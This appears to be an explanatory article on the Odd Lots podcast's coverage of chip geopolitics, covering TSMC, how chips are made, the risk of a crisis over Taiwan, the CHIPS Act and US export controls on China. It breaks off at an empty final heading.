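# Tracy Alloway and Odd Lots on chip geopolitics, TSMC and US export controls

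## What is Odd Lots, and how did a markets podcast come to cover chips?

Tracy Alloway and Joe Weisenthal host Odd Lots, a Bloomberg podcast about finance, markets and economics that began in 2015. Since late 2020 they have often covered semiconductors, or chips, which are pieces of silicon with up to billions of microscopic switches called transistors. Chips supply the processing power, or compute, that artificial intelligence runs on. The United States and China have also come into dispute over chips, as the United States restricts their sale to China and China wants to make its own. Much of that dispute concerns Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes the most advanced chips for nearly every large American designer.

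### The show and its hosts

Weisenthal ran Bloomberg's digital markets coverage when he hired Alloway from the Financial Times in January 2015 (Roush, 2015, *Alloway named executive editor of Bloomberg Markets*). She had covered Wall Street for the paper and had been deputy editor of its markets blog, FT Alphaville. She later worked in Abu Dhabi and then Hong Kong, according to FreightWaves' *Tracy Alloway*. In Hong Kong she headed the Asia Pacific news desk and "helped to commission and coordinate Bloomberg journalism across the region", according to her Bloomberg staff biography, *Tracy Alloway*. She then moved back to New York to concentrate on the podcast. She also has a degree in international relations.

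The hosts usually interview one specialist per episode, for 40 minutes to an hour. They talk between themselves first, often about what they do not understand, and discuss the interview after the guest has left. They tend to give their own opinions in these opening and closing conversations. During the interview they mostly ask questions, and they will raise arguments they do not hold themselves.

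### The chip episodes, 2020 to 2022

In Odd Lots' *What the US Just Did to China's Semiconductor Industry* (2022), Alloway said from memory that the show's first conversations about chips were in "like late 2019". The published episodes suggest they began about a year later. The chip series opened on 30 November 2020 with Odd Lots' *How the Number One U.S. Semiconductor Company Stumbled* (2020), an interview about Intel with Stacy Rasgon, who follows chip companies for the research firm Bernstein. In September 2021, Bloomberg wrote that the show had been discussing chips "for almost a year now". Alloway may have been thinking of older episodes on Chinese technology, since Weisenthal began the Rasgon interview by calling China's drive for the technological lead a recurring topic.

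More episodes followed quickly. In Bloomberg's *Apple Is at the Cutting Edge of a Revolution in Chips* (2020), the newsletter writer Doug O'Loughlin discussed Apple's M1 and the shift towards chips specialized for one kind of task. Willy Shih, a Harvard Business School professor and former IBM employee, was the guest on Odd Lots' *How the U.S. Lost Chip Dominance and How It Can Be Regained* (2021) in mid-January. Bloomberg's *The Story of How TSMC Came to Dominate the World* (2021) followed eleven days later, with Tim Culpan, a Bloomberg columnist who had reported from Taipei for over 20 years. He discussed TSMC's origins, the reasons for its dominance, its geopolitical importance and what might plausibly dislodge it, and said it is virtually impossible to find consumer hardware in which the company has had no part. That same week, the analyst Dan Wang discussed China's own industry in *Dan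 Wang on China's Mission to Be a World Leader in Semiconductors* (2021).

By then carmakers were running out of chips, and Rasgon returned on 22 February for Odd Lots' *This Is How the World Ended up with a Shortage of Semiconductors* (2021). Another 2021 episode, *How to Make the U.S. Semiconductor Industry Boom Again*, covered policy. Chris Miller, a Tufts University historian then finishing his book *Chip War*, first appeared in *ASML, the Obscure Powerhouse at the Cutting Edge of Chip Technology*, which Bloomberg released on 15 November 2021. Alloway predicted at the start that the hosts would only discover "some other hidden component" and have to make another episode.

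The transcripts of these conversations vary in quality. The October 2022 transcript names the speaker of every line. The transcripts of the first Rasgon interview and the Shih interview were produced by software, which put all three speakers under one label, garbled names and dropped numbers. The ASML transcript was edited, but most of the hosts' lines carry no name. In these three transcripts, a remark can be attributed to Alloway only where the context makes the speaker clear, such as when Shih begins his answer "Well, Tracy". Bloomberg's episode pages are more reliable for dates and subjects.

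### How a chip gets made

Rasgon, Shih and Miller together described most of the route a chip takes. A GPU (graphics processing unit) can serve as an example. Developers train and run most AI models on GPUs, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them.

The first step is design, in which Nvidia's engineers decide what the chip will do and how its circuits will fit together. Nvidia is called fabless because it has no fab, or chip factory, of its own. For most of its history it has used TSMC as its foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. In *TSMC Founder Morris Chang*, an interview from January 2025, Chang recalled that this began in about 1997 with a letter sent by ordinary post from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose small company had some promising chips and nobody to make them.

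Design software is the second step. Nobody can place billions of transistors by hand, so engineers use specialised programs to lay out and check the circuits. Shih credited these tools with making it possible to separate design from manufacture. The separation is incomplete, because each manufacturing process has its own design rules. Rasgon told Odd Lots that Intel would have to redo its existing designs from the beginning for TSMC to make them.

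Equipment comes third and accounts for more than half the cost of a new fab. The best-known machines do lithography, which prints patterns with light. Miller explained the process to Odd Lots roughly like this. The fab coats a silicon disc, called a wafer, with chemicals that react to light. A machine then shines light through a mask that holds the pattern, leaving shapes on the wafer that go on to form the transistors. An iPhone processor in 2021 had about 10 billion transistors. Finer shapes generally need shorter wavelengths. Older machines use light of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while EUV lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light of 13.5 nanometres.

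Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines. It shipped 31 of them in 2020, at an average of about 140 million euros each. Miller put the number of ASML's suppliers at around 4,000, many of them the only source of their part, and he thought a rival would need a decade and many billions of dollars to catch up. He also stressed how American the machine is. Intel invested $200 million in EUV in the early 1990s, US national laboratories helped build the prototypes, and the light source comes from San Diego. Washington preferred ASML to Nikon as the company to commercialise the technology because it was worried about depending on Japan. Chipmakers also need machines besides those for lithography. Companies such as Applied Materials in California build the ones that lay down films a few atoms thick, and others make the instruments for finding defects.

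Manufacture is the fourth step, and for the Nvidia chip it takes place in a TSMC fab in Taiwan. The wafer goes through hundreds of operations, and a fault in any of them can ruin a chip. The share of working chips at the end is the yield. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, the overall yield is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times. Shih used this to show Odd Lots why the business is so unforgiving. The transcript has him speaking of "seven steps", but his results only make sense with about 700:

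| Success rate at each step | Yield after 700 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.1% |
| 99.9% | about 50% |

Even the second line describes a disaster for a factory that, on Shih's estimate, costs $20 billion. (Rasgon had said $10 billion about six weeks earlier. Either way, few companies can pay it.)

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation, or process node, in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. The newest in production is called the leading edge, and older ones are the lagging edge. Rasgon told listeners not to take the numbers literally. When TSMC went from "20" to "16" nanometres, it changed the shape of its transistors without making them smaller, and one company's 10-nanometre process is not equivalent to another's.

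In the fifth step, packaging, workers or machines test the finished wafer, cut it into individual chips and mount these in protective cases with electrical connections. A GPU shares its package with stacks of memory chips. Packaged chips go to a manufacturer that fits them onto server boards, and the servers go to a data centre. Shih traced this route for an Intel server processor. It starts in a fab in Hillsboro, Oregon, goes to China, Vietnam or Malaysia for testing and packaging, passes through an Asian distribution centre to a board maker, probably in China, and ends up in a data centre on the Columbia River, about a hundred miles from where it began. Companies started sending chips to Asia for packaging when rows of people at microscopes wired them into their cases by hand. Machines do that work now, and Shih thought the United States could win back packaging fairly soon.

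Miller was much more doubtful about an entirely domestic supply chain. He called it "a fantasy" and said nobody in the industry thought a trillion dollars over ten years would buy one of comparable efficiency. That seems hard to dispute, since a new fab in Arizona would still need machines from the Dutch company ASML, which itself depends on thousands of suppliers.

### Why TSMC came to lead

Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, after a long career at Texas Instruments. By the time of Acquired's *TSMC* (2021), the company was making nearly all the leading-edge chips for Nvidia, Apple, Qualcomm and AMD, and some for Intel. It sells no chips of its own design, which looks like a limitation, and for years Intel presented designing and manufacturing its own chips as its great strength.

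Rasgon attributed the reversal mostly to money. A leading-edge fab needs an enormous volume of sales to pay for itself. Hardly any single chip company has that volume, but a foundry can combine the orders of dozens. Shih added that manufacturers also learn from volume. The more wafers a fab processes, the more faults its engineers find and correct. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, as he called it, which people have in their heads and never write down. When Alloway asked him for the first step towards restoring American capacity, he called it a tough question and said he agreed with those who wanted Intel to open its own foundry. But he acknowledged that Intel's foundry customers would be its competitors, who might wonder why they should help it. TSMC does not have this problem because it sells no products that compete with its customers' products.

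TSMC's lead was not inevitable. Ten years before the Shih interview, Intel was two generations ahead, and Miller attributed much of the change to one judgement about timing. Intel had funded the early work on EUV lithography but then decided the machines would not be ready for mass production, while TSMC bet that they would be. TSMC bought about half of the EUV machines in operation, and its engineers worked with ASML's in Taiwan to learn how to run them. This fits Rasgon's account of why Intel's 10-nanometre process arrived five or six years late. Without EUV, Intel had to print some layers in several passes, and it was also trying to pack in far more transistors than usual. Rasgon said he had no idea what had gone wrong with the next generation, at 7 nanometres. Meanwhile, AMD had moved its production to TSMC and was taking customers from Intel.

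In the ASML episode, one of the hosts compared TSMC to "the central bank of chips" because its capacity almost dictates everyone else's. The comparison still fits. Fox News Radio's *Is the AI Chip Boom Built to Last?* (2026) reported that demand from AI had brought the company record profits by October 2026. A month later, Parekh's newsletter issue *AI* (2026) called TSMC the "Fed of AI" and quoted a report by The Information that it was drawing up plans to make advanced memory chips as well. Nvidia, now its biggest customer, had asked it to.

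### From the car-chip shortage to security

Most people first heard about the chip shortage because of cars. Miller told Odd Lots in 2022 that demand for chips had grown faster than supply. Supply had "increased dramatically" in 2020 and 2021, although the obvious explanation at the time was that the pandemic had closed factories and reduced it. Carmakers cut their chip orders early in 2020, expecting a slump, just as people working from home were buying computers and phones. When the carmakers tried to order again a few months later, the chipmakers had given their capacity to other customers. Miller blamed poor planning by the car industry, and thought factory fires and a Texas ice storm had probably done as much harm to chip production as Covid.

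Alloway had half anticipated the answer. In her question she withdrew the word "shortage" and suggested "uneven distribution" instead, and Miller agreed with that description. EY's *How the chip crisis is driving carmakers to rethink supply chain tactics* (2021) gave a similar account during the crisis, in which car suppliers cancelled their orders without realising how long new ones would take to arrive. EY also put the car industry at only 10% of chipmakers' revenue, against about a third each for communications and computers, so chipmakers had less reason to prioritise carmakers. Bad planning was probably not the only cause, though. In February 2021 Odd Lots had presented the shortage as partly a structural problem, because so few companies could manufacture at scale. A buyer that loses its place in one manufacturer's queue suffers more when there are few other manufacturers to turn to.

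Alloway said in October 2022 that Covid first made everyone notice chips, and that they then became "an issue of strategic and even military importance". That fairly describes public attention, but the podcast had discussed security since its first chip episode, in which Rasgon worried about what it would mean if Intel, one of only three companies left at the leading edge, handed its production to Taiwan. Six weeks later, Shih warned Odd Lots that the United States had "weaponized supply chains" against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and might invite the same treatment. Miller's ASML interview ended on export controls, the government rules that ban sales abroad or require a license for them, and he returned eleven months later because Washington had just tightened them sharply.

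The shortage changed the politics. Miller doubted that Congress would have passed the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking, in the way it did if Covid had not made the problem feel real to ordinary people. Yet, as one of the hosts noted in the Odd Lots conversation about ASML, carmakers were mostly short of cheap, older chips, whereas the strategic argument is chiefly about the most advanced ones.

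Odd Lots has since covered a different kind of shortage, caused by AI. In February 2026, in Bloomberg's *Ray Wang on How AI Is Causing DRAM Prices to Surge*, an analyst from the research firm SemiAnalysis explained why memory had become so scarce and expensive. By then, Alloway's own Bloomberg pages carried many related pieces. In one week that June, when she returned to Hong Kong for the first time since leaving, they included an interview with the data-centre company CoreWeave about the market for compute, a newsletter headed "A Data Center Is a Bank", and *Anjney Midha's Plan to Radically Lower the Price of Compute* (2026), on turning GPUs into a utility.

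## Are advanced chips strategic in the way oil is, and what depends on Taiwan?

By October 2022 people commonly called semiconductors the new oil, but Alloway was not convinced. On Odd Lots, she pointed out to Miller that oil is a finite resource found only in certain places, whereas a country with enough money and expertise can build chip fabs, and the United States already had a few. She asked him how chips were like oil and how they differed.

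Miller accepted that oil and chips differ, but he thought oil production was spread more widely. Saudi Arabia produces 10% or 15% of the world's oil. Taiwan, he said, made over a third of the world's processor chips each year and 90% of the most advanced ones, and ASML was the only maker of EUV machines. Not even OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, has that large a share of its market. A cut-off is therefore a greater worry for chips than for oil.

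Alloway kept to her view, telling Weisenthal after Miller had left that chip capacity can be built, though it takes years and vast amounts of money and is far harder than installing an oil rig. The two positions are compatible, because Miller was describing how exposed buyers would be if supply stopped tomorrow and Alloway was describing what they could do about it over a decade or more. Oil is also used up when it is burned, while a GPU in a data centre keeps working for years, so a halt in Taiwan's production would stop the supply of new compute but leave existing compute running.

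### From chips to AI, and from Taiwan to Hormuz

Weisenthal made the oil comparison himself in 2024, this time about AI models. He told Odd Lots listeners that the United States, China, Saudi Arabia and Europe all seemed to want their own AI, almost as if it were oil. Alloway agreed that people now discussed AI "almost as a strategic resource". She said nobody had ever called for a national strategy for software as a service, the kind companies rent over the internet, such as Slack or Salesforce. She wondered whether the difference was that governments want control over their own data. The guests were Jordan Schneider, who founded the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, and Kevin Xu, a technology investor who writes the newsletter Interconnected. Weisenthal asked them whether AI really was a special case or the industry had simply marketed it well.

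Xu's answer was cultural. The leading large language models had been trained mostly on text from the American and western European internet, so a government may see them as a record of other countries' history and public debate. Schneider said that competing states try to maximise national power, which he reduced to the size of the economy and the strength of the military. He thought AI had more potential than any other current technology to change both, though he acknowledged that people still disagreed about how much.

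These reasons call for different amounts of compute. A country with Xu's concern might be content with a modest model trained on its own language. A country that wants to stay ahead of a rival, as in Schneider's argument, wants as much compute as it can get, and nearly all the chips for it come from Taiwan.

During its war with the United States, Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, and took about a fifth of the world's oil off the market. The May 2026 Odd Lots episode *How Taiwan Became the World's Most Perilous Geopolitical Chokepoint* began with that closure as a comparison for chips. The guest was Eyck Freymann, a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution who had just published a book on deterring a war over Taiwan. Alloway asked whether the world could go for weeks without advanced compute. Freymann thought losing Taiwan's fabs would mean a "hard reset"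 of the world economy.

Bloomberg estimated that a large war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of global output, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy*. That is more than the combined cost of the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, expected even days or weeks without chip production to affect the supply and price of many goods.

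But the quickest damage would probably come through the stock market. In The Wire China's *Eyck Freymann on Defending Taiwan* (2026), Freymann doubted that the financial system could absorb the fall in technology shares that any Taiwan crisis would cause, and asked what governments would do if the Nasdaq index dropped 25% in a day. Share prices depend on chips that TSMC has yet to make, so companies that own data centres could lose much of their value while their existing data centres kept running for weeks. A chip crisis is therefore partly a matter of expectations, unlike petrol stations running out of fuel.

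### How a crisis over Taiwan could unfold

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that China's Communist Party regards as part of China. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Uniting America's National Powers to Prevent a War Over Taiwan*, Freymann called the island the unfinished business of the Chinese civil war. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has tied Taiwan to a programme of "national rejuvenation" with a deadline of 2049. China's claim to the island is much older than TSMC, and China would presumably still make it if every fab closed.

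Freymann also thinks the United States has more important interests in Taiwan than chips. He told The Wire China that geography matters more, because a Chinese navy based in Taiwan could surround Japan and the Philippines, and that the credibility of American promises matters most. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) accepts that the island is a potential chokepoint but rejects chips as a reason to go to war.

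In 2022, Alloway asked Miller whether China could keep making chips if it invaded Taiwan and took over the fabs. He put the probability at close to zero. Fabs contain explosive gases and some of the most precise machinery ever made. Even if the buildings survived, China would still need TSMC's engineers to work willingly instead of sabotaging production, and it would need chemicals from Japan. Freymann gave much the same answer to Chandran (2026), in *Taiwan's chips power the global economy. China holds the leverage*, and added that TSMC itself has said the fabs would be inoperable. Miller worried that some Chinese analysts talked about seizing them anyway, and he was not sure the country's leaders knew enough about chipmaking to see why that was a fantasy.

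An invasion would also be very difficult. China would have to land tens of thousands of soldiers on beaches where Taiwan already expects them, and keep supplying them with food and fuel across a strait full of mines and drones. A blockade, in which nobody gets in or out, would take much less force. Iran had shown at Hormuz that a country with no working navy can stop shipping if captains are frightened enough. Freymann still considers a blockade a poor first move for Beijing. It would be an act of war against civilians and would trap about a million foreigners. Shippers would lose their insurance for the whole region, including China's own ports, and the United States would have time to bring in forces and allies.

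Freymann thinks a customs "quarantine" is more likely and more dangerous. Beijing would announce that Chinese customs law applies to Taiwan and begin with spot inspections, which it has already attempted a couple of times. It might then demand passenger and cargo lists from airlines, and eventually require ships to clear customs in a mainland port. Private carriers would probably comply, because they would struggle to get insurance otherwise. At first, TSMC would keep making chips and customers might keep receiving them, but China could tighten its control whenever it liked. Freymann told the Freeman Spogli Institute that this is how China could get the fabs intact.

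Washington could send naval convoys to bring chipmaking supplies in and GPUs out. It could also disable the fabs with bombs or a cyberattack, but the president who ordered that would be starting the financial crisis himself. Freymann also worries about what he calls coercive mobilisation, in which China openly prepares for an invasion. Markets would fall and companies would beg for a settlement before anybody fired, and Beijing could still decide later whether to attack.

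Miller had also thought that coercion short of war was more plausible than a landing. He suggested that if Taiwan doubted American help would come, it might give in to pressure to change its rules on access to TSMC's fabs. The two men's agreement is weak evidence, since both are judging the intentions of a secretive government, and Freymann told Chandran that nobody knows what China would do. Their point about the fabs is stronger because it is based on how chipmaking works.

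### Does mutual dependence protect Taiwan?

At the end of the 2022 episode, Alloway said she worried that somebody could use chips to hold the global economy hostage, as Russia had to some extent done with oil and gas. Weisenthal shared the worry, but it seemed to him very hard to hurt an enemy this way without hurting yourself, because everyone in the chip business, from Japanese chemical makers to American software companies, depends on everyone else.

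His argument is close to the "silicon shield" idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it because a war would do too much damage to China and the world. Trade figures give the idea some support, since over half of Taiwan's chip exports still go to China, according to Vision of Humanity. It also warns that the industry's importance could make control of the island more tempting.

Freymann told Chandran that the shield is real but overrated. Washington and Beijing both want TSMC to keep working, which discourages the most catastrophic kinds of war. But it does little against a quarantine, in which the chips "just couldn't get out unless China said so". He also doubts that the United States could put pressure on China in a crisis by denying it the chips. Chips are small, valuable and easy to send through third countries, and European and Japanese companies that depend partly on Chinese sales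 would have to cooperate for years.

Freymann also objects more broadly to relying on economic ties for peace, since they did not prevent the First World War. In a crisis over Taiwan, they might even restrain the United States rather than China. If China's opening move causes little disruption, Washington has to decide whether to wreck the world economy in response, and "maybe we're actually deterring ourselves", he told The Wire China. *Defending Taiwan* (2026), a summary of his book, argues that the threat of economic ruin is much weaker than the threat of nuclear retaliation. A president can launch missiles alone, but sanctions need other countries to cooperate and voters to accept the economic harm.

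Recent American behaviour partly supports Freymann's view. President Trump announced very high tariffs on China in April 2025 and retreated when stocks and bonds fell. Freymann says the United States was seeking peace with Iran a year later because it could not tolerate even a little economic pressure.

Weisenthal was right that a chip war would hurt whoever started it, but that deters an attacker only if it expects to suffer more than it can stand, or more than its opponent can. His reply therefore doesn't resolve Alloway's worry. But China is vulnerable too, because export manufacturing employs nearly 100 million of its workers. Freymann believes China could survive losing American trade, but not losing long-term access to the markets of both the United States and its allies. Mutual dependence may therefore matter more in a long confrontation than in its first weeks.

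Much depends on what China thinks the United States would do in those weeks. American policy is strategic ambiguity, which *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* (Turpin, 2026) defines as declining to say publicly whether the United States would intervene if China attacked. Turpin wants less ambiguity. Freymann would keep the policy but explain it differently, as "structured ambiguity". He thinks Beijing has taken the current policy to mean that anything short of shooting is allowed. He wants Washington to make clear that it will answer each new act of pressure in proportion, for example with closer defence or trade ties to Taipei, and that it may act before the first shot if it learns that Xi has decided to move.

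Freymann's economic plan, developed with Hugo Bromley, is called "avalanche decoupling". The government would rank the goods that the country depends on China to supply. For each of the most critical, it would publish a schedule of rising tariffs or shrinking quotas that would continue until buying from China was no longer practical. Companies would know the dates in advance, so they could move production at the lowest cost. Freymann would start with drone parts, because American manufacturers cannot currently build a drone without Chinese components, and would extend the method to perhaps 1% of trade with China in peacetime. In a crisis, the same method could cover 20% or 50% of that trade.

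The plan avoids the sudden shock that forced Trump's retreat, but it is slow and needs allies to help catch Chinese goods that arrive through other countries. For the first months of a quarantine, Freymann recommends large-scale government spending and central bank support, as in the early pandemic.

### The CHIPS Act as an insurance policy

For chips, the slow part of such a plan began with the CHIPS Act in 2022, before Freymann's book. Miller told Odd Lots that the law was the biggest American move in semiconductor policy since the 1980s, when Washington threatened tariffs to make Japan limit its chip exports. It set aside $39 billion to subsidise manufacturing, mostly of leading-edge chips, and about $12 billion for research and development. The United States then made 10% or 15% of the world's chips. Miller expected that share to rise but not to get anywhere near 50% soon.

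When Weisenthal asked what would count as success, Miller suggested thinking of the Act as "an insurance policy" against a conflict that cut off Taiwan's chips. Even a modest reduction in dependence would reduce the harm from such a conflict and leave China with less to threaten. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) used the same phrase for its proposals to bring production home. The comparison explains why a government might pay for fabs that make no commercial sense. Miller recognised that it also makes failure hard to detect, because the buyer of insurance hopes never to claim. He offered a stricter test for the research money, saying it would have failed if nobody could clearly trace commercial successes to the spending after ten years.

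Odd Lots returned to the question in *This Is How We'll Know If the CHIPS Act Is Working*. By then there were already worries about roadblocks and "unforced errors".

Alloway also asked Miller whether the United States was aligned with its allies, since building up its own industry meant taking market share from TSMC, a major company in Taiwan, which it was supposed to be protecting. Miller agreed that there was "a bit of a zero-sum dynamic". TSMC and its South Korean rival Samsung both prefer to keep most of their factories and research at home, for business and political reasons. Subsidies partly compensate them, but TSMC would not have asked for this arrangement. Japan's subsidy caused less friction because it paid TSMC to build a plant for older kinds of chip that Sony needed, which took no leading-edge production from Taiwan.

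She also raised a harsher possibility from Miller's book, that Washington might use export controls on American design software and machines to push Taiwan into sharing its technology. Miller knew of think-tank papers and conversations in Washington about the idea, but no talks between governments. He thought officials would hesitate to treat a partner that way. But everyone in the industry knew the United States had the power to do it, and he supposed that this influenced both governments.

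### TSMC's move abroad

In the same interview, Miller judged that TSMC was not planning to diversify dramatically away from Taiwan. It was opening one fairly small facility in Arizona, but most of its investment would stay in Taiwan, and it felt only "a little bit of pressure" to do otherwise.

The pressure has since grown. *TSMC's Silicon Shield* (Seitz, 2025) reports that Trump called for an end to the CHIPS Act in March 2025, but his administration still wanted the factories. It aims to meet 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the end of his term, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona with its results for the second quarter of 2026, enough for four more fabs. That brought the total to $265 billion, according to TechSoda's *Inside TSMC's $265 Billion US Chip Gambit*, or nearly seven times what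 the CHIPS Act set aside for manufacturing. These commitments will take years to turn into chips. The Arizona project has already had delays and cost overruns, and the Casimir Pulaski Foundation describes the plant there as making previous-generation chips.

Miller was right, however, about where the most advanced production would stay. The Stimson Center still puts about 90% of it in Taiwan, the same share he gave in 2022. Freymann told Chandran that TSMC makes 99% of the chips used to train the most capable AI models. So many publications repeat the 90% figure that it is safer to read it as "nearly all" than as a new measurement. Some, including DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), give it as TSMC's share, and others as Taiwan's. The difference hardly mattered when all of TSMC's best fabs were in Taiwan, but it will matter a good deal as production in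 Arizona grows, because chips that TSMC makes in Phoenix do not have to cross the Taiwan Strait.

Forecasts suggest a gradual change. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, expected planned investments to give the United States almost 30% of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032. That range includes chips several generations old, so the American share of the newest chips could be much lower. Taiwan's government has called moving 40% of the island's chip capacity to the United States "impossible". That 40% is a share of Taiwan's capacity, which is easy to confuse with 40% of American demand.

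Freymann told Chandran that Taiwan's government has banned TSMC from making its most advanced chips abroad, which keeps the newest process on the island whatever the company builds in Arizona. A later government could change the rule. The ruling Democratic Progressive Party gained ground in the 2026 local elections, according to APARC, a Stanford research centre, while the Kuomintang, which favours closer relations with Beijing, held the four big northern cities. Freymann advises Washington to be ready to work with either party, and says the Kuomintang's positions depend on which faction leads it.

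The official description of the May 2026 episode includes the question of whether the silicon shield can last forever. Every fab in Arizona gives the United States some protection against losing Taiwan, and so perhaps slightly less reason to defend it. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, rejected that concern in Taiwan News, arguing that demand is growing fast enough for TSMC to expand everywhere and that its foreign plants have won Taiwan friends in Japan and Germany. His confidence depends on the island continuing to make the best chips. Freymann's case for defending Taiwan depends much less on chips, but an American president facing a market crash might not be persuaded by it.

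## What do US export controls restrict, and have they held?

US export controls are meant to hold back Chinese chipmaking and keep the best AI chips from Chinese buyers. They complement the CHIPS Act, which Congress passed to increase American chipmaking. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. It issued a sweeping new set on 7 October 2022, the same week that Miller's *Chip War* came out.

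When Miller told Odd Lots that month that the direction of policy had been clear for some time, Alloway interrupted him to ask, "Wait, was the trajectory clear?" She remembered a lot of noise about technology security under Trump, but thought nobody had expected Biden to take it so far, and she asked how extreme the new rules were. Miller thought who was president mattered less than the worry that had been growing among officials at the Pentagon, the Commerce Department and the National Security Council since late in the Obama administration. They believed computing power would be critical to future military strength, and they doubted they could stop chips sold in China from reaching its armed forces.

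US controls on chip exports predate the rivalry with China. During the Cold War, the United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking machines to the Soviet Union. Most chips then had a military use, and some of the earliest went into missile guidance computers. Miller said that about 98% of chips now go to civilian uses, so controls with a military purpose also stop a lot of ordinary trade.

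### The rules of October 2022

Before October, according to Miller, nobody could ship the most advanced chipmaking equipment, especially EUV machines, to China. Washington had also barred particular Chinese companies, including Huawei and others with suspected military links, from buying American technology. Some of these companies could not use TSMC's fabs either, because TSMC depends on American equipment.

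The new rules extended the equipment ban to tools up to three generations behind the leading edge, so suppliers could no longer send machines to any Chinese fab making processors at 16 nanometres or below. The rules also stopped sales of the GPUs that data centres use for AI, and of chips for Chinese supercomputers. They restricted "US persons", meaning American citizens, green card holders and companies, from working with many Chinese chip firms. Miller said this restriction had surprised the industry most. The chief executives of some of China's biggest chip companies had dual citizenship and might have to choose between their jobs and their American passports.

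Alloway had also singled out this part as one of the most extreme. At least one company was already sending staff home or cutting off their access at work. She asked whether exemptions might soften the rules without a formal repeal. Miller expected exemptions for foreign companies with fabs in China, such as TSMC and the big South Korean chipmakers. Almost everything else faced a "presumption of denial", meaning a company may apply for a licence but should expect a refusal. He thought many would not bother to apply. The administration had spent two years on the rules, and he did not believe their breadth was accidental.

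He expected Chinese orders for Dutch and Japanese equipment to fall along with orders for American equipment, since there is "no point in buying half a production line". Companies close to the leading edge would suffer immediately. Apple had reportedly planned to use memory chips from the Chinese firm YMTC in a large share of its iPhones, then dropped the plan.

Alloway's suspicion about softening proved better founded than Miller's answer suggested, although the softening took almost three years and came from a different president.

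### Stockpiles, smuggling and rented chips

By the summer of 2024, Chinese companies had found several ways to get more compute. Schneider told Odd Lots that they were stockpiling chips, including billions of dollars' worth of the best ones Nvidia could still legally sell them. He said smuggling was "starting to be a real thing" and mentioned moves in Washington to stop Chinese firms from using restricted chips in data centres abroad.

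This last practice, called remote access, exploited a gap in the design of the controls, which covered the movement of chips. If a Chinese company rents GPUs in Malaysia, the chips stay there and only data crosses the border.

Xu treated the smuggling as a sign that the controls were working. China could not make enough good GPUs of its own, so developers smuggled in Nvidia's or used VPNs to hide their location and reach OpenAI's models. That reading is reasonable, because developers would have little reason to smuggle chips they could easily buy. But smuggling also weakens the controls, and neither guest gave the figures needed to judge how much.

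His other claim has held up very well. He said Nvidia's new products were no longer really single chips. The company sold eight GPUs linked by fast connections, and would soon sell 36 and then 72 as one system, because training a large model takes a huge number of processors working together. He concluded that the important question was how efficiently a country could acquire and use whole systems, and that the chip war was becoming a "cloud war". One of the hosts said afterwards that the distinction was useful. It also helps explain why renting appeals to Chinese developers. Smugglers have to deliver thousands of GPUs, which somebody then has to connect, whereas the GPUs in a foreign data centre are already connected.

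Odd Lots returned to the problem in 2025 with *The Big Gulf AI Deal That's Divided the White House*, in which the Bloomberg reporter Mackenzie Hawkins discussed large American chip sales to Gulf states. One objection to the sales was that some of the technology might leak to China.

Schneider also declined to predict what Trump would do if he won the 2024 election, calling him "of two minds". In his first term, Trump ran a sophisticated campaign against Huawei but rescued ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, after a call from Xi. His second term has confirmed Schneider's description.

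### Selling to China again

In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20, a weaker GPU that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. The requirement amounted to a ban, but the administration reversed it in July. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. A payment does not change what a chip can do, so the arrangement is hard to describe as a security measure, and it made the controls look negotiable.

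Trump went further in December 2025 and approved sales of the H200 to selected Chinese customers, this time for a 25% share. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but it has more than six times the computing power of an H20 by the measure BIS uses.

Beijing had already told Chinese technology companies to avoid the chips Nvidia made for China, and it resisted the H200 too. The internet policy scholar Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, complains that American debate ignores this resistance. Hawks have to explain why China would refuse something so valuable to it, and supporters of sales have to explain how America can make China dependent on its chips if Beijing keeps refusing them.

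### China's answer

In 2022, Alloway asked Miller whether China would retaliate with concrete measures. He doubted that it had a good option. When the US put Huawei on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, China "issued some angry statements" and did nothing more. Miller concluded that China expected any retaliation to leave it worse off. He thought the October rules were far more serious and would bring more political pressure to respond, but China still depended on imported chips and its economy was weak. He said he was not sure whether it would retaliate.

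He was roughly right for a while. In 2023 China barred the American memory maker Micron from its critical infrastructure and began requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, two metals chipmakers use. Neither move did enough damage to change American policy.

China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, missiles and factory machinery. In April 2025, Beijing responded to Trump's tariffs by requiring export licences for seven of them, and some carmakers soon had to halt production. That October it announced much wider controls, which would have covered foreign products containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of the month, China suspended the new controls for a year, and the United States suspended a rule extending the Entity List to companies majority-owned by those already on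 it.

Miller had looked for ways China could retaliate through chips and electronics, where it was weak. China instead used metals, a product outside the industry that it could withhold with little harm to itself and that the United States could not quickly replace. China imposed the April controls in response to tariffs, not chip rules, so they don't directly contradict his forecast, but in October Washington gave up an export control to get the metals flowing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, gives fear of Chinese retaliation as one of the main reasons to expect that the United States will not commit fully to strict controls.

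### The Megaspeed affair

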